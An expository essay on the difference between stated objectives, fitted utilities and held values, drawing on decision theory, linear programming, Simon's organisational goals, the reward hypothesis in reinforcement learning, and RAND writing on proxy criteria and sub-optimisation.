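# Stated objectives and held values in models of agents

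## Three things called an agent's objective

Economics, operations research and decision theory (the study of how agents choose and ought to choose) mostly use a function to describe an agent, which may be a shopper, a firm, an animal or a program. The modeller gives every option a number, and the agent in the model takes the option with the highest number, or the lowest if lower numbers are better. This function is usually called the agent's objective, but people use that name for at least three different things.

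Suppose a firm that repairs farm machinery tells its dispatcher to minimise delivery cost. That instruction is a *stated objective*, a criterion that someone has written down as the thing to maximise or minimise. An analyst studies a year of the dispatcher's decisions and finds that cost alone does not explain them, because she often pays extra for a fast van. By trial and error, the analyst finds that the dispatcher always chooses the option with the lowest total of the cost in pounds plus £20 for each hour the customer waits. The negative of this total is a *fitted utility*, a function built so that maximising it reproduces an agent's preferences or choices. The dispatcher has never thought in pounds per hour. She cares about not letting customers down, which is one of her *held values*, the things an agent actually cares about, whether or not anyone has written them down.

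The formula fits because every customer that year had a machine standing idle. It stops fitting when a farmer says that tomorrow will do. The formula still charges £20 an hour for his wait, but the dispatcher sends the cheap truck because the delay lets nobody down.

Each of the three can change while the other two stay put. If the firm rewrites the instruction as "minimise fuel" and the memo lies unread, the stated objective has changed and nothing about the dispatcher has. If customers start giving the date by which they need a part, she will send more parts by the slow truck, and an analyst working from the new record will fit a smaller charge per hour, although she cares about the same thing under the same instruction. Or the firm could replace her with someone who is indifferent to customers and merely hates angry phone calls. Should he make the same choices, the same function fits them,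 and only the held values differ. So any two of the three can come apart without a change in the third. (The firm may not want low cost for its own sake either; cost may be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for profit.)

Real route planners behave something like this. *Vehicle routing by learning from historical solutions* (2019), a study done with a small transport company, describes planners who optimise for their own objectives and preferences when they modify routes. *Learn-n-Route* (2021) cites a 2013 finding by Ceikute and Jensen that local drivers often prefer paths that are not optimal in travel time or cost.

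The analyst's job is called inverse optimisation. Ordinary optimisation starts from an objective and computes the best decision. Inverse optimisation starts from decisions and looks for an objective, constraints, or both that would make those decisions exactly or approximately optimal (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, *Inverse Optimization*, 2021). Constraints matter here because a dispatcher who never sends the truck down a certain lane may dislike the lane or may know that the truck does not fit under its bridge, and the record of routes looks the same either way. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (2026) deals with cases like the bridge, where planners reject or rework mathematically sound plans because fewer routes are workable in practice than in the model.

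### Acts, states and outcomes

Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, write an optimisation problem as minimising f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and gᵢ(x) = 0. Here x is what the decision-maker chooses, such as which part goes on which vehicle. The *objective function* f₀ gives each choice a number. The remaining functions are *constraints*, which rule out some choices altogether, such as loading a truck beyond its capacity. The objective ranks the choices that remain. If cost and speed both appear in the objective, a little more speed can make up for a little more cost, but no amount of speed can make an overloaded truck acceptable.

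This format leaves out luck, which the dispatcher's results depend on. The standard vocabulary for choice under uncertainty comes from Savage (1972), *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. A *state* describes every relevant aspect of the world that the agent does not control. An *outcome* (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the agent. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Each act has one outcome if the egg is good and another if it is rotten.

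The dispatcher's version covers one spare part on one wet morning and has two acts and two states. The van takes a hill road that never floods.

| | Valley road clear | Valley road flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Send the shared truck | £60, arrives in 4 hours | £60, arrives in 14 hours |
| Send a van | £150, arrives in 3 hours | £150, arrives in 3 hours |

A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. Many economists read it as a disposition to choose, most philosophers as a judgement about which option is better. A *utility* is a number that stands for how high an outcome comes in the agent's preferences, and the *expected utility* of an act is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

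EU(act) = p(state 1) × u(outcome in state 1) + p(state 2) × u(outcome in state 2) + …

The fitted utility gives the truck −140 on a clear road (£60 plus four hours at £20 an hour) and −340 on a flooded one, and gives the van −210 on either. If the chance of a flood is 0.4, the truck's expected utility is 0.6 × (−140) + 0.4 × (−340) = −220, which is ten lower than the van's. The truck would have the higher expected utility if the chance of a flood were below 0.35. The stated objective favours the truck whatever the probability, since the truck costs less in both columns. The table doesn't show which vehicle the dispatcher's held values favour, because it records pounds and hours but not what the farmer was promised.

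### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The analyst found a utility function by trying formulas. A *representation theorem* instead proves that any preferences satisfying certain axioms (conditions on how the preferences relate to one another) can be described as maximising some function.

The simplest result of this kind does not involve chance. Any ranking of a finite list of options that has no gaps and no cycles has a utility function, because one can give the worst option the lowest number and count upwards. These numbers show only the order of the options, so they cannot be used to evaluate gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one pair of prospects has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four prospects in the same order but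 raises the second pair's average to 5, which is higher than the first pair's.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, solved this problem by asking about lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. To find how far up the scale Bangkok lies, we can offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

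This assumes that people value lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that assumption from four axioms about preferences over lotteries:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
- *Transitivity.* If B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then C ranks at least as high as A. Someone who violates this by strictly preferring A to C can trade A for B, trade B for C, pay a little to swap C for A, and end up where she began with less money.
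- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every small chance of it in return for a modest gain. Many people balk at this when the bad outcome is death and the gain is ten dollars, although, as the encyclopedia observes, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.
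- *Independence.* If B is at least as good as A, then it stays at least as good after one mixes the same chance of the same third thing into both.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. (It also assumes that the agent treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall chances.)

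Savage retells the proof, which starts by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between those two, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, that lottery can replace the outcome wherever it is a prize in a bigger lottery. Replacing every prize this way reduces any lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and a bigger chance is better. For example, a coin toss between Bangkok (utility ¾) and Amsterdam (utility 0) reduces to a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, and 3/8 is the expected utility of the toss, ½ × ¾ + ½ × 0.

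The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4, and the new function is four times the old one plus one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries in this way, the other functions that do so are exactly those of the form a × u + b, with a positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are the same in all these functions. Arbital's *Utility function* gives no ice cream a utility of 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. The step from vanilla to chocolate is then 60% of the step from nothing to vanilla, and it stays 60% if every number is doubled or increased by five.

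So the analyst can restate the dispatcher's fitted utility in pence, or subtract a fixed overhead from every delivery, and it will make no difference to her choices. Charging for the square of the hours, however, would change which gambles she should accept. She also has no definite total amount of utility, and her utilities can't be compared with someone else's on this basis alone. Two people can rank every holiday and every lottery identically even if one loves their shared first choice, Cardiff, and the other thinks it only the least bad option. Utility is also not a further good that the agent pursues. The person in Arbital's example wants the ice cream, and a utility function can fit her choices without existing anywhere in her head.

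### What Savage added

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the odds in each lottery are given. The valley road has no given odds, so the 0.4 probability of the flood needs another source. Savage showed that such probabilities can also be derived from preferences.

Savage pictures a person with two eggs, one brown and one white. Someone offers the person a dollar for choosing an egg that turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs with good ones either way, so the choice affects only who gets the dollar. If the person chooses the brown egg, Savage counts the brown egg's being good as the more probable event for that person. The same method can compare a flood with a run of coin tosses. Ten tosses of a coin that the dispatcher believes to be fair have 1,024 equally likely sequences. She is offered a choice between a prize if the road floods and the same prize if the tosses produce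 a sequence on a given list, and the list is lengthened until she switches to the coin. If she chooses the flood when the list has 409 sequences and the coin when it has 410, her probability for the flood is about 0.4.

For this to work in general her preferences among acts have to satisfy several postulates. They must be complete and transitive. When two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must make no difference to which act she prefers; Savage named the idea the sure-thing principle. Her ranking of outcomes must not depend on which state obtains, and which event she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. She must not be indifferent to everything. The last main postulate requires that she can divide the possible states into events so improbable that changing what an act yields in any one of them never overturns a strict preference, which does the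 work of the fair coin without assuming that one exists. (A seventh, more technical postulate deals with acts that have infinitely many possible outcomes.)

Savage proved that, given these, there is exactly one probability function over states, and a utility function over outcomes that is again unique up to scale and an added constant, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The result requires her to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even those no dispatcher could arrange, such as sending a truck that takes four hours if the road floods and fourteen if it is clear. Her act must also not influence the states, as Bradley (2014) explains in *Decision Theory*. That condition holds here because sending the van does not affect whether the valley floods.

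Savage did not think that people always satisfy the postulates. He granted that they make a crude theory of behaviour, and said that he used them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". Either theorem requires only consistency. Savage's outcomes can involve money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others or the will of God, and he leaves the ranking to the agent. Thoma argues in *Decision Theory* that expected utility theory in general rules out certain combinations of preferences but prescribes no particular ends. Philosophers disagree about whether a utility function describes anything in an agent's mind, but on either view the axioms do not specify what is worth wanting. If all the dispatcher's preferences were reversed, so that she would rather leave a farmer stranded than get him his part, they would satisfy the axioms just as well.

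## Why writing down one objective makes a decision solvable and gradable

Consistency alone does not determine what an agent wants, so anyone who hopes to compute a decision has to write down an objective. American military planners before 1947 generally did not, according to *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1981). In 1946, colleagues of George Dantzig, a mathematician advising the US Air Force Comptroller, challenged him to find a faster way to schedule deployment, training and supply. His first model recorded what each activity used and produced, but it had no objective. The planners relied instead on a large number of ground rules, which those in authority issued case by case. Without these rules, there would usually have been an astronomical number of workable plans and no way to choose among them.

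Dantzig thinks the planners ignored objectives because they had no means of computing with them. Suppose a planner must assign 70 men to 70 jobs, and each pairing of a man with a job has a known benefit. There are only 4,900 pairings, but there are 70! (70 × 69 × 68 × ... × 1) ways to give everyone a job, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰. A computer checking a billion complete assignments every second since the Big Bang would have checked only about 5 × 10²⁶ of them. The planner could have stated the goal of maximizing total benefit clearly, but would have had no practical way to find the assignment that achieved it. Mathematicians showed no more interest in objectives than the planners did. A 1936 thesis cites 42 papers on systems of linear inequalities, and according to Dantzig, in *Linear Programming*, none of them mentions an objective function.

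In mid-1947 Dantzig threw out the ground rules and put an explicit objective in their place. The result was a *linear programme*, a problem in which the objective is a weighted sum of the quantities to be chosen, and every constraint is a limit on such a sum. Cottle (2024), in *George B. Dantzig*, points out that objective functions were not Dantzig's invention, and that the novelty lay in bringing them into military planning. That summer Dantzig also proposed the simplex method for solving these problems. The constraints mark out a region with flat sides and sharp corners, and if there is a best plan at all, at least one corner is a best plan. The method starts at a corner, moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a better total, and stops when no neighbour is better. In the assignment problem the corners are the 70! assignments themselves, yet the method needs to visit very few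 of them. By 1981 an IBM mainframe could find the best one in about a second. (Victor Klee and George Minty later constructed problems on which the simplex method takes exponentially long, but practical problems rarely behave like theirs.)

The method can't start without an objective, because nothing would define a better total. It also has to be an objective the method can handle. When Dantzig presented linear programming to a meeting of economists and statisticians, Harold Hotelling objected that we all know the world is nonlinear. John von Neumann answered for Dantzig that people should use the model only if their application satisfies its axioms. Dantzig later conceded that the world is nonlinear, though linear inequalities can approximate much of it.

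Other modellers have made the same trade-off. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Herbert Simon (1978) recalls helping to build a model of a company that has to set production and employment while its orders fluctuate. He and his co-workers assumed that all the company's costs were quadratic, because the best decision rule is then linear and easy to compute. That rule is the best one for a company with quadratic costs, but Simon says it is at most satisfactory for a real company.

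Dantzig also believed that planners without an objective had come to mistake means for ends. In his example, a military commander says that his goal is to win the war. When pressed on how, a Navy man says to build battleships, and an Air Force general says to build a great fleet of bombers. Building bombers then becomes a goal with its own ground rules. If planners had an explicit measure of success, they could compare battleships and bombers by how much each added to it. This is a fair point about ground rules, but it does not supply a measure of success in war. Nobody has written "win the war" as a weighted sum, and the widespread use of linear programming that Dantzig reports in the petroleum and chemical industries was for minimising cost.

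### A linear programme with two unknowns

The firm that repairs farm machinery has a mechanic with four hours left in the day. He can spend x hours on harvesters and y hours on tractors, so x + y is at most 4. Only three hours of harvester work are waiting, so x is at most 3, and neither number can be negative. An hour on harvesters earns £30 and gets two machines running. An hour on tractors earns £20 and gets three running. Profit in tens of pounds is therefore 3x + 2y, and the number of machines running is 2x + 3y. The region of possible plans has four corners:

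| Plan (x, y) | Profit, 3x + 2y | Machines running, 2x + 3y |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 6 |
| (3, 1) | 11 | 9 |
| (0, 4) | 8 | 12 |

An *optimum* is a plan that no other possible plan beats on the objective. If the objective is profit, the optimum is (3, 1). If it is the number of machines running, the optimum is (0, 4). The mechanic, the hours and the work waiting are the same in both cases.

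The *regret* of a plan is the difference between the best available result and the plan's own result, both measured by the same objective. The mechanic's plan (3, 1) has zero regret when the objective is profit. Suppose the firm switches its objective to the number of machines running and he keeps the same plan. He gets nine machines running when he could have had twelve, so his regret is now 3.

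The *shadow price* of a limit is how much the best total improves when the limit loosens by one unit. If the mechanic can work a fifth hour, the most profitable plan becomes (3, 2) and profit rises from 11 to 13. The shadow price of his time is therefore 2, and the firm should be willing to pay up to £20 for an hour of overtime. One more hour of waiting harvester work would be worth 1, because he could then do (4, 0) for a profit of 12. These prices depend on the objective as well as the workshop. If the firm instead counts machines running, the fifth hour is worth three machines and the extra harvester work is worth nothing.

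Shadow prices also give a quick proof that a plan is optimal. Profit can be rewritten as

3x + 2y = 2(x + y) + x.

Since x + y is at most 4 and x is at most 3, profit is at most 2 × 4 + 3 = 11, and (3, 1) reaches 11. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the two shadow prices. By duality, every linear programme with an optimum has a proof of this kind. Dantzig first heard of duality from von Neumann in October 1947.

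So an outsider who has never met the mechanic can check his plan, calculate how far it falls short, and tell the firm what another hour is worth. Simon calls behaviour "substantively rational" when it is appropriate to given goals within given limits, and he notes that rationality in this sense depends on the actor only through his goals. Given 3x + 2y, the outsider needs to know nothing else about what the mechanic wants. But the grade measures only performance on that formula, and if the formula is only a proxy for what the firm wants, a perfect grade may be of little use to the firm.

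### Without an exchange rate

Suppose the firm cares about both profit and the number of machines running, but has not decided how much of one it would give up for the other. It can still rule out some plans. One plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The plan (3, 0) yields a profit of 9 and six running machines, while (3, 1) yields 11 and nine, so (3, 1) dominates (3, 0). The firm can also discard any other plan that leaves the mechanic idle for part of the afternoon.

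The remaining plans are all the ways of filling the four hours from (3, 1) through (2, 2) and (1, 3) to (0, 4), including the fractions in between. Each hour that he moves from tractors to harvesters adds £10 and leaves one machine fewer running. None of these plans dominates another, so to rank them the firm has to put a price on getting a machine running, which it can't calculate from the problem as given. At any price above £10, (0, 4) is best, and at any price below £10, (3, 1) is best. At exactly £10, all of them tie.

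Spreen's (2023) text on multiobjective programming covers the usual ways to handle several objectives. A modeller can combine them into one utility function, look for a plan that comes as close as possible to a target on each, or list all the undominated plans. If the modeller stops at the list, someone else still has to choose from it.

The economist Roland McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, compares an analyst who lacks a single objective to a consumers' magazine that describes the characteristics of different television sets and leaves the choice to the reader. McKean considered this work useful, but it doesn't identify the best set.

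He also borrowed a point about the word "efficiency" from Frank Knight, an economist at the University of Chicago. We call a steam engine efficient if it produces a lot of useful output for its input. If we counted all output, not just useful output, every engine would be 100 per cent efficient, because energy is conserved. An engine that wastes most of its fuel as heat may still be an efficient way for a particular business to make money. Likewise, the mechanic's plan (3, 1) is an efficient use of four hours for making profit but a poor one for getting machines running. Without an objective, we can't say whether the mechanic worked efficiently.

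### Simon's objection that goals are constraints

All of this assumes that one requirement is the objective and the rest are limits on pursuing it. In a 1964 article on the concept of an organisational goal, Simon denied that organisations generally work this way. A decision in a company has to satisfy many requirements at once, and he thought it clearer to call the whole set the goal than to pick out one. He thought that when people do single one out, they do so because it bears on the decision-maker's motives or guides the search for possible plans.

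The mechanic example partly supports this view. If he is told to maximise profit with at least ten machines running by evening, the best plan is (2, 2), which earns £100 and gets exactly ten running. If he is told instead to maximise the number of machines running while earning at least £100, the best plan is still (2, 2). An observer who saw only the plan could not tell which requirement was the objective and which was the constraint, and the mechanic may not have an answer either.

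With a fifth hour, however, the two instructions lead to different choices. If he is maximising profit with a floor of ten machines, he chooses (3, 2), which earns £130 and gets twelve running. If he is maximising machines with a floor of £100, he chooses (0, 5), which earns £100 and gets fifteen running. The choices differ because he wants as much of the objective as he can get, but only enough of the constrained quantity to meet its floor. So although either quantity could be labelled the objective when describing what he did with four hours, the label matters when telling him what to do with five.

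The same choice arises in one of the first problems formulated as an optimisation, finding the cheapest adequate diet. In the NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, cost is the objective, and the required amounts of nutrients such as calories, vitamins and minerals are constraints. One could equally fix a budget and maximise protein. The guide warns that the resulting menu may be hard to eat, because the formulation leaves out taste and variety. A cook would probably treat them as requirements rather than as an objective.

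In the 1930s, Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree about what the recreation programme was for, but they argued constantly over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. They could not follow textbook economics and shift money until the last dollar did equal good in either use, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did. The public works man saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the recreation man saw it as a place for children to play together under adult guidance. Simon argued that when people cannot connect a goal to particular actions, they judge decisions by subordinate goals that they can connect to actions, and that nothing uniquely determines which subordinate goals those will be.

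He proposed that people in this position often *satisfice*: they decide what would be good enough and take the first option they find that meets that standard. If the mechanic is content with £90 and nine machines, (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all pass, and he takes whichever occurs to him first. We can still grade his choice, but only as a pass or a fail.

In *The Concept of Organizational Goal*, Mohr (1973) was unconvinced in important respects by the attempts of Simon and several others to bypass the concept of a goal in organisational research. He agreed with them that organisations have many goals, and that finding out what these are is an empirical matter.

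### Payoffs by stipulation

Philosophers and game theorists can avoid the trouble in Milwaukee, because in a thought experiment they are free to say what everything is worth. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. There are two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000. An opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take that box alone, and has left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both. The story stipulates that you care only about the money and that each dollar counts the same:

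| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

People who would take one box and people who would take both agree on every number in this table but disagree about which probabilities to multiply the numbers by. One-boxers typically use the probability of each state given the act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking the opaque box has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Two-boxers reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and the choice can't change that. They use the same probability that the box is full for both rows, so taking both comes out 1,000 ahead whatever that probability is. Philosophers call the one-boxers' rule evidential decision theory and the two-boxers'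 rule causal decision theory.

The stipulation fixes the objective, so only the decision rule is left to argue about. Without it, someone might take one box because taking both feels greedy, or take both for the pleasure of proving the predictor wrong. That person would have different utilities, so her choice would not be evidence about which rule is right.

The game theorist Ken Binmore has insisted on this reading of payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each faces these payoffs:

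| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. A common objection is that decent people will cooperate because they care about each other. Binmore answers that the payoffs already include everything the players care about, including each other, and that if they don't, someone has written down the wrong game.

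Suppose the numbers in the table were sums of money, and each player cares as much about the other's money as about her own. Then her payoff is the total that the two receive. Cooperating gives her 4 if the other cooperates and 3 if the other defects, while defecting gives her 3 and 2. Cooperating is now better whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma. Sympathy is a reason to change the payoffs in the table. Binmore holds that once the payoffs account for sympathy, it can't be a further reason to choose an action with a lower payoff.

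This makes the argument for defecting very secure but limits where it applies. An author can declare that a payoff table includes everything the players care about, but an experimenter who pays volunteers in dollars knows only what they were paid. If the volunteers cooperate, they may be reasoning badly or they may value something besides the money, and the payments alone don't show which. There is also a danger that theorists will make the theory fit any behaviour by redescribing the outcomes.

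### What a single reward assumes

Newcomb's problem needs one number for each outcome. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, usually uses a number at every step, called the reward, and trains the program to make the total as large as possible. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal or purpose can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

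Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what goals are like. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find exactly what conditions goals must meet for it to hold. They define a *history* as a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories. In a given environment, one policy is better than another if, from some length onward, the histories it tends to produce rank higher. The reward for a step must be *Markov*, meaning that it may depend only on the latest observation and action. Each step also has a *discount*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies all later rewards.

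Four of their five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. These guarantee a utility for every history, and one could simply define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But then the reward would depend on the entire past, and computing it might take a complete memory. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any step t and any two continuations A and B,

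u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is the discount for the step. Putting the same step in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them or wipe it out, but it may not enlarge the difference or reverse it. They state the axiom purely in terms of preferences between lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose the utilities. When the discount is 1, it amounts to this: given an even chance of A or B, the agent does not mind which of them has the extra step in front.

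Their theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r, a discount γ and a utility u representing the ranking, such that the empty history has a utility of 0 and

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every step t and history h. Applying the formula over and over turns the utility of a history into a discounted sum of rewards. The reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility also allows one to add a constant, but adding a constant to every reward would favour long histories over short ones, because they would collect it more often.

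Ordinary goals can easily break the fifth axiom. Someone who prefers soup to salad may prefer soup followed by salad to two bowls of soup. Putting soup first reverses the ranking, so no reward that depends only on the current dish can represent these preferences. A reward can represent them if the description of the current step includes what the person has already eaten. In cases like this, the axiom limits what the modeller can leave out of that description more than it limits what a person can want.

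Violations of completeness and independence are harder to repair by adding memory. Someone who has no view about how to trade justice against mercy, not even that they weigh the same, violates completeness. Independence fails for many goals of the form Simon described. Suppose the repair firm wants the highest expected profit, provided that it expects to break no more than one promise a day. A cautious plan earns £100 and breaks one promise. A bolder plan earns £300 and breaks two, so the firm rejects it. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the firm follows its plan or stays closed, earning nothing and breaking no promises. With the cautious plan, the firm expects £50 and half a broken promise. With the bold plan, it expects £150 and one broken promise, which is within the limit. The firm now prefers the bold plan, even though the chance of closing is the same for both, and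 this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints on expected totals can violate both independence and continuity. Because the firm's ranking of such lotteries violates independence, no single reward can represent all of it.

Experiments by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others show that people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues respond by distinguishing how a person pursues a goal from the goal itself. Their theorem covers goals that can be expressed rationally. Their response doesn't settle whether all human goals can be expressed that way, which is most of what a critic of the hypothesis would want to know.

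So far, the agent that maximises has also held the preferences. In practice the preferences usually belong to a designer, and Bowling and colleagues extend the result to this case. The designer now ranks histories of its own observations, which may include more than the agent observes. For example, a firm that trains a routing program might see complaints from farmers that never reach the program. If the firm's ranking satisfies the axioms, the firm can compute a reward from its own observations and send the program only that number, already discounted. The reward then represents the firm's goal. The theorem does not require the program to have any preference about farmers, and it does not cover what a program trained on those numbers comes to pursue.

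In 2021, David Abel and colleagues started with tasks and asked whether a Markov reward could express them. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel's group considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of fixed-length sequences of states and actions. Each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In one of their counterexamples, a courier goes back and forth between two towns and has a red jacket and a blue one. She must wear a different colour in each town, but either assignment is acceptable. The reward can depend only on the town she is in and the jacket she is wearing. Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. Then red and blue must be equally good in each town, since each is used there by an optimal policy. But then wearing red in both towns is also optimal, even though it breaks the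 requirement. Bowling and colleagues trace this to a violation of their fifth axiom, and a later paper by Abel and colleagues shows that a richer state resolves it. If the state includes the jacket she wore in the last town, the reward can be higher when she changes jackets.

More memory does not help with their other counterexample. It has two states, and an agent that takes a certain action in the first never reaches the second. A policy is acceptable only if it takes this action and *would* take a particular action in the second state if it got there. A policy that takes the same first action but would act differently in the second state produces the same histories, so it collects the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that a preference between policies depends only on the histories they lead to. They find it unsatisfying to define a goal by behaviour in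 situations that never arise. Yet people do seem to want things of this kind. An employer may want a night watchman who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody will ever offer him one.

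## When the written criterion is a proxy for what is wanted

When a firm writes down an objective, it usually chooses something it can measure. McKean and Charles Hitch, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, thought analysts made this choice far too casually. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, called this choice the criterion problem and complained that analysts usually "solved" it by taking the first plausible payoff function that came to mind. He said that calculating with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question.

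McKean defined a criterion as a practical substitute for the function we would like to maximise. His example is a firm that delivers machine parts. The firm would like to know its profit under each delivery system, but nobody can confidently trace a system's effect on sales, revenue and finally profit. So its analysts settle for a criterion that is easier to estimate, such as the most deliveries for a given budget, or the lowest cost of reaching every customer within 48 hours.

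He also told a story about a motorcycle policeman near Chicago chasing a speeding driver. The policeman had almost caught up when the driver, whose rebuilt car could do 120 miles an hour, accelerated. The policeman thought his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong. He had been judging his speed by how fast the gap was closing, which had worked well until then.

### Incomplete optimisation and sub-optimisation

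McKean gave three reasons why optimisation is always incomplete:

- Analysts compare only some of the alternatives. A firm that compares rail with its own trucks may overlook air freight. In principle, everything it could buy competes for the same money, including pianos and gumdrops.
- They can allow for only a few of the events outside their control. The local market might boom, or the management might move the plant, and either could reverse the answer.
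- The criterion is always imperfect. Even "maximise profit" is incomplete when the future is uncertain, because one policy may earn more now and less later, and another may earn more in every period but risk a huge loss. To choose between them, the firm needs a function that weighs profits by date and by risk, and McKean thought we know this function no better than we know a person's utility function.

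He concluded that nobody can show that incomplete optimisation generally leads towards what we want. Some of it may do worse than flipping coins.

*Sub-optimisation*, a special case of this, means choosing from a relatively narrow list of options at a level of an organisation below the top. Any large organisation has to work this way, because its directors cannot make every decision. But each department may then do well on its own test at the expense of the whole. For example, a delivery department that minimises its own costs may raise another department's costs, or reject trucks whose painted sides would have helped the advertising department.

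McKean particularly distrusted ratios. Suppose a sales department has to maximise sales per pound of selling expense. It can spend £100 to bring in £1,000, or £1,000 to bring in £5,000. The smaller campaign brings in £10 per pound spent and the larger one only £5, but if the goods cost nothing, the larger campaign leaves the firm with £4,000 instead of £900.

His rule was that a department should use the criterion that top executives would use if they examined the same problem. This is sensible, but hard to follow from inside a department. One alternative is to charge departments for what they use, but McKean's military example shows where this can fail. Soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance will look after it much as the Defense Department wants. If they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the allowance, they might economise in ways the Defense Department would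 not want.

### Ships in harbour

In 1956 the mathematician Bernard Koopman gave an address on fallacies in operations research, the use of scientific methods to choose between policies. Hitch (1956) replied in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, examining one of Koopman's examples more closely. In the example, an analyst has to find the best formation for warships that protect a convoy by forming a screen around it. The suggested criterion for defence was the probability of keeping enemy submarines from getting through the screen.

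Hitch pointed out that one can probably minimise penetrations by keeping all the ships in harbour. If the analyst adds a constraint that the ships must sail, the best answer appears to be an extremely dense screen. But dense screens use up escorts, so there will be few screens, perhaps too few to get enough shipping across the Atlantic. The analyst could add another constraint to deal with that.

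By this stage the constraints largely determine the choice, much as ground rules did for the Air Force's planners before Dantzig. Hitch warned against any criterion that needs repeated hedging by constraints to keep it from giving absurd results. The purpose of a screen is to increase the flow of war shipping, and the criterion has to be consistent with that.

This can be consistent with Simon's view that most goals are sets of constraints. A dietitian who requires enough vitamins is stating something she wants from the start. The convoy analyst adds constraints after seeing each absurd answer, and can add only those he notices are missing. If the next answer is bad in a less obvious way than leaving the fleet in port, he may recommend it.

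Hitch also claimed that conclusions are extremely sensitive to the criterion and that exceptions are hard to find. In his experience, conclusions depended far more on the criterion than on the choice of mathematical model, which analysts debated at length. His evidence was mostly that experience, plus one study of airport parking lots. The claim is true of the mechanic, whose best plan changes with the objective, but not of every problem, since a plan that dominates all the others is best on any criterion that rises with each objective.

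Some analysts avoided choosing a criterion by leaving the choice to the client. Hitch objected that this lets the client define the problem, which no self-respecting scientist allows in his own field. Others listed every criterion they could think of and had a computer optimise for each in turn. They then either took something like a majority vote, as if all the criteria were equally good, or gave the client all the results. Hitch thought that a client given several conflicting solutions that seemed equally plausible would be more confused than before.

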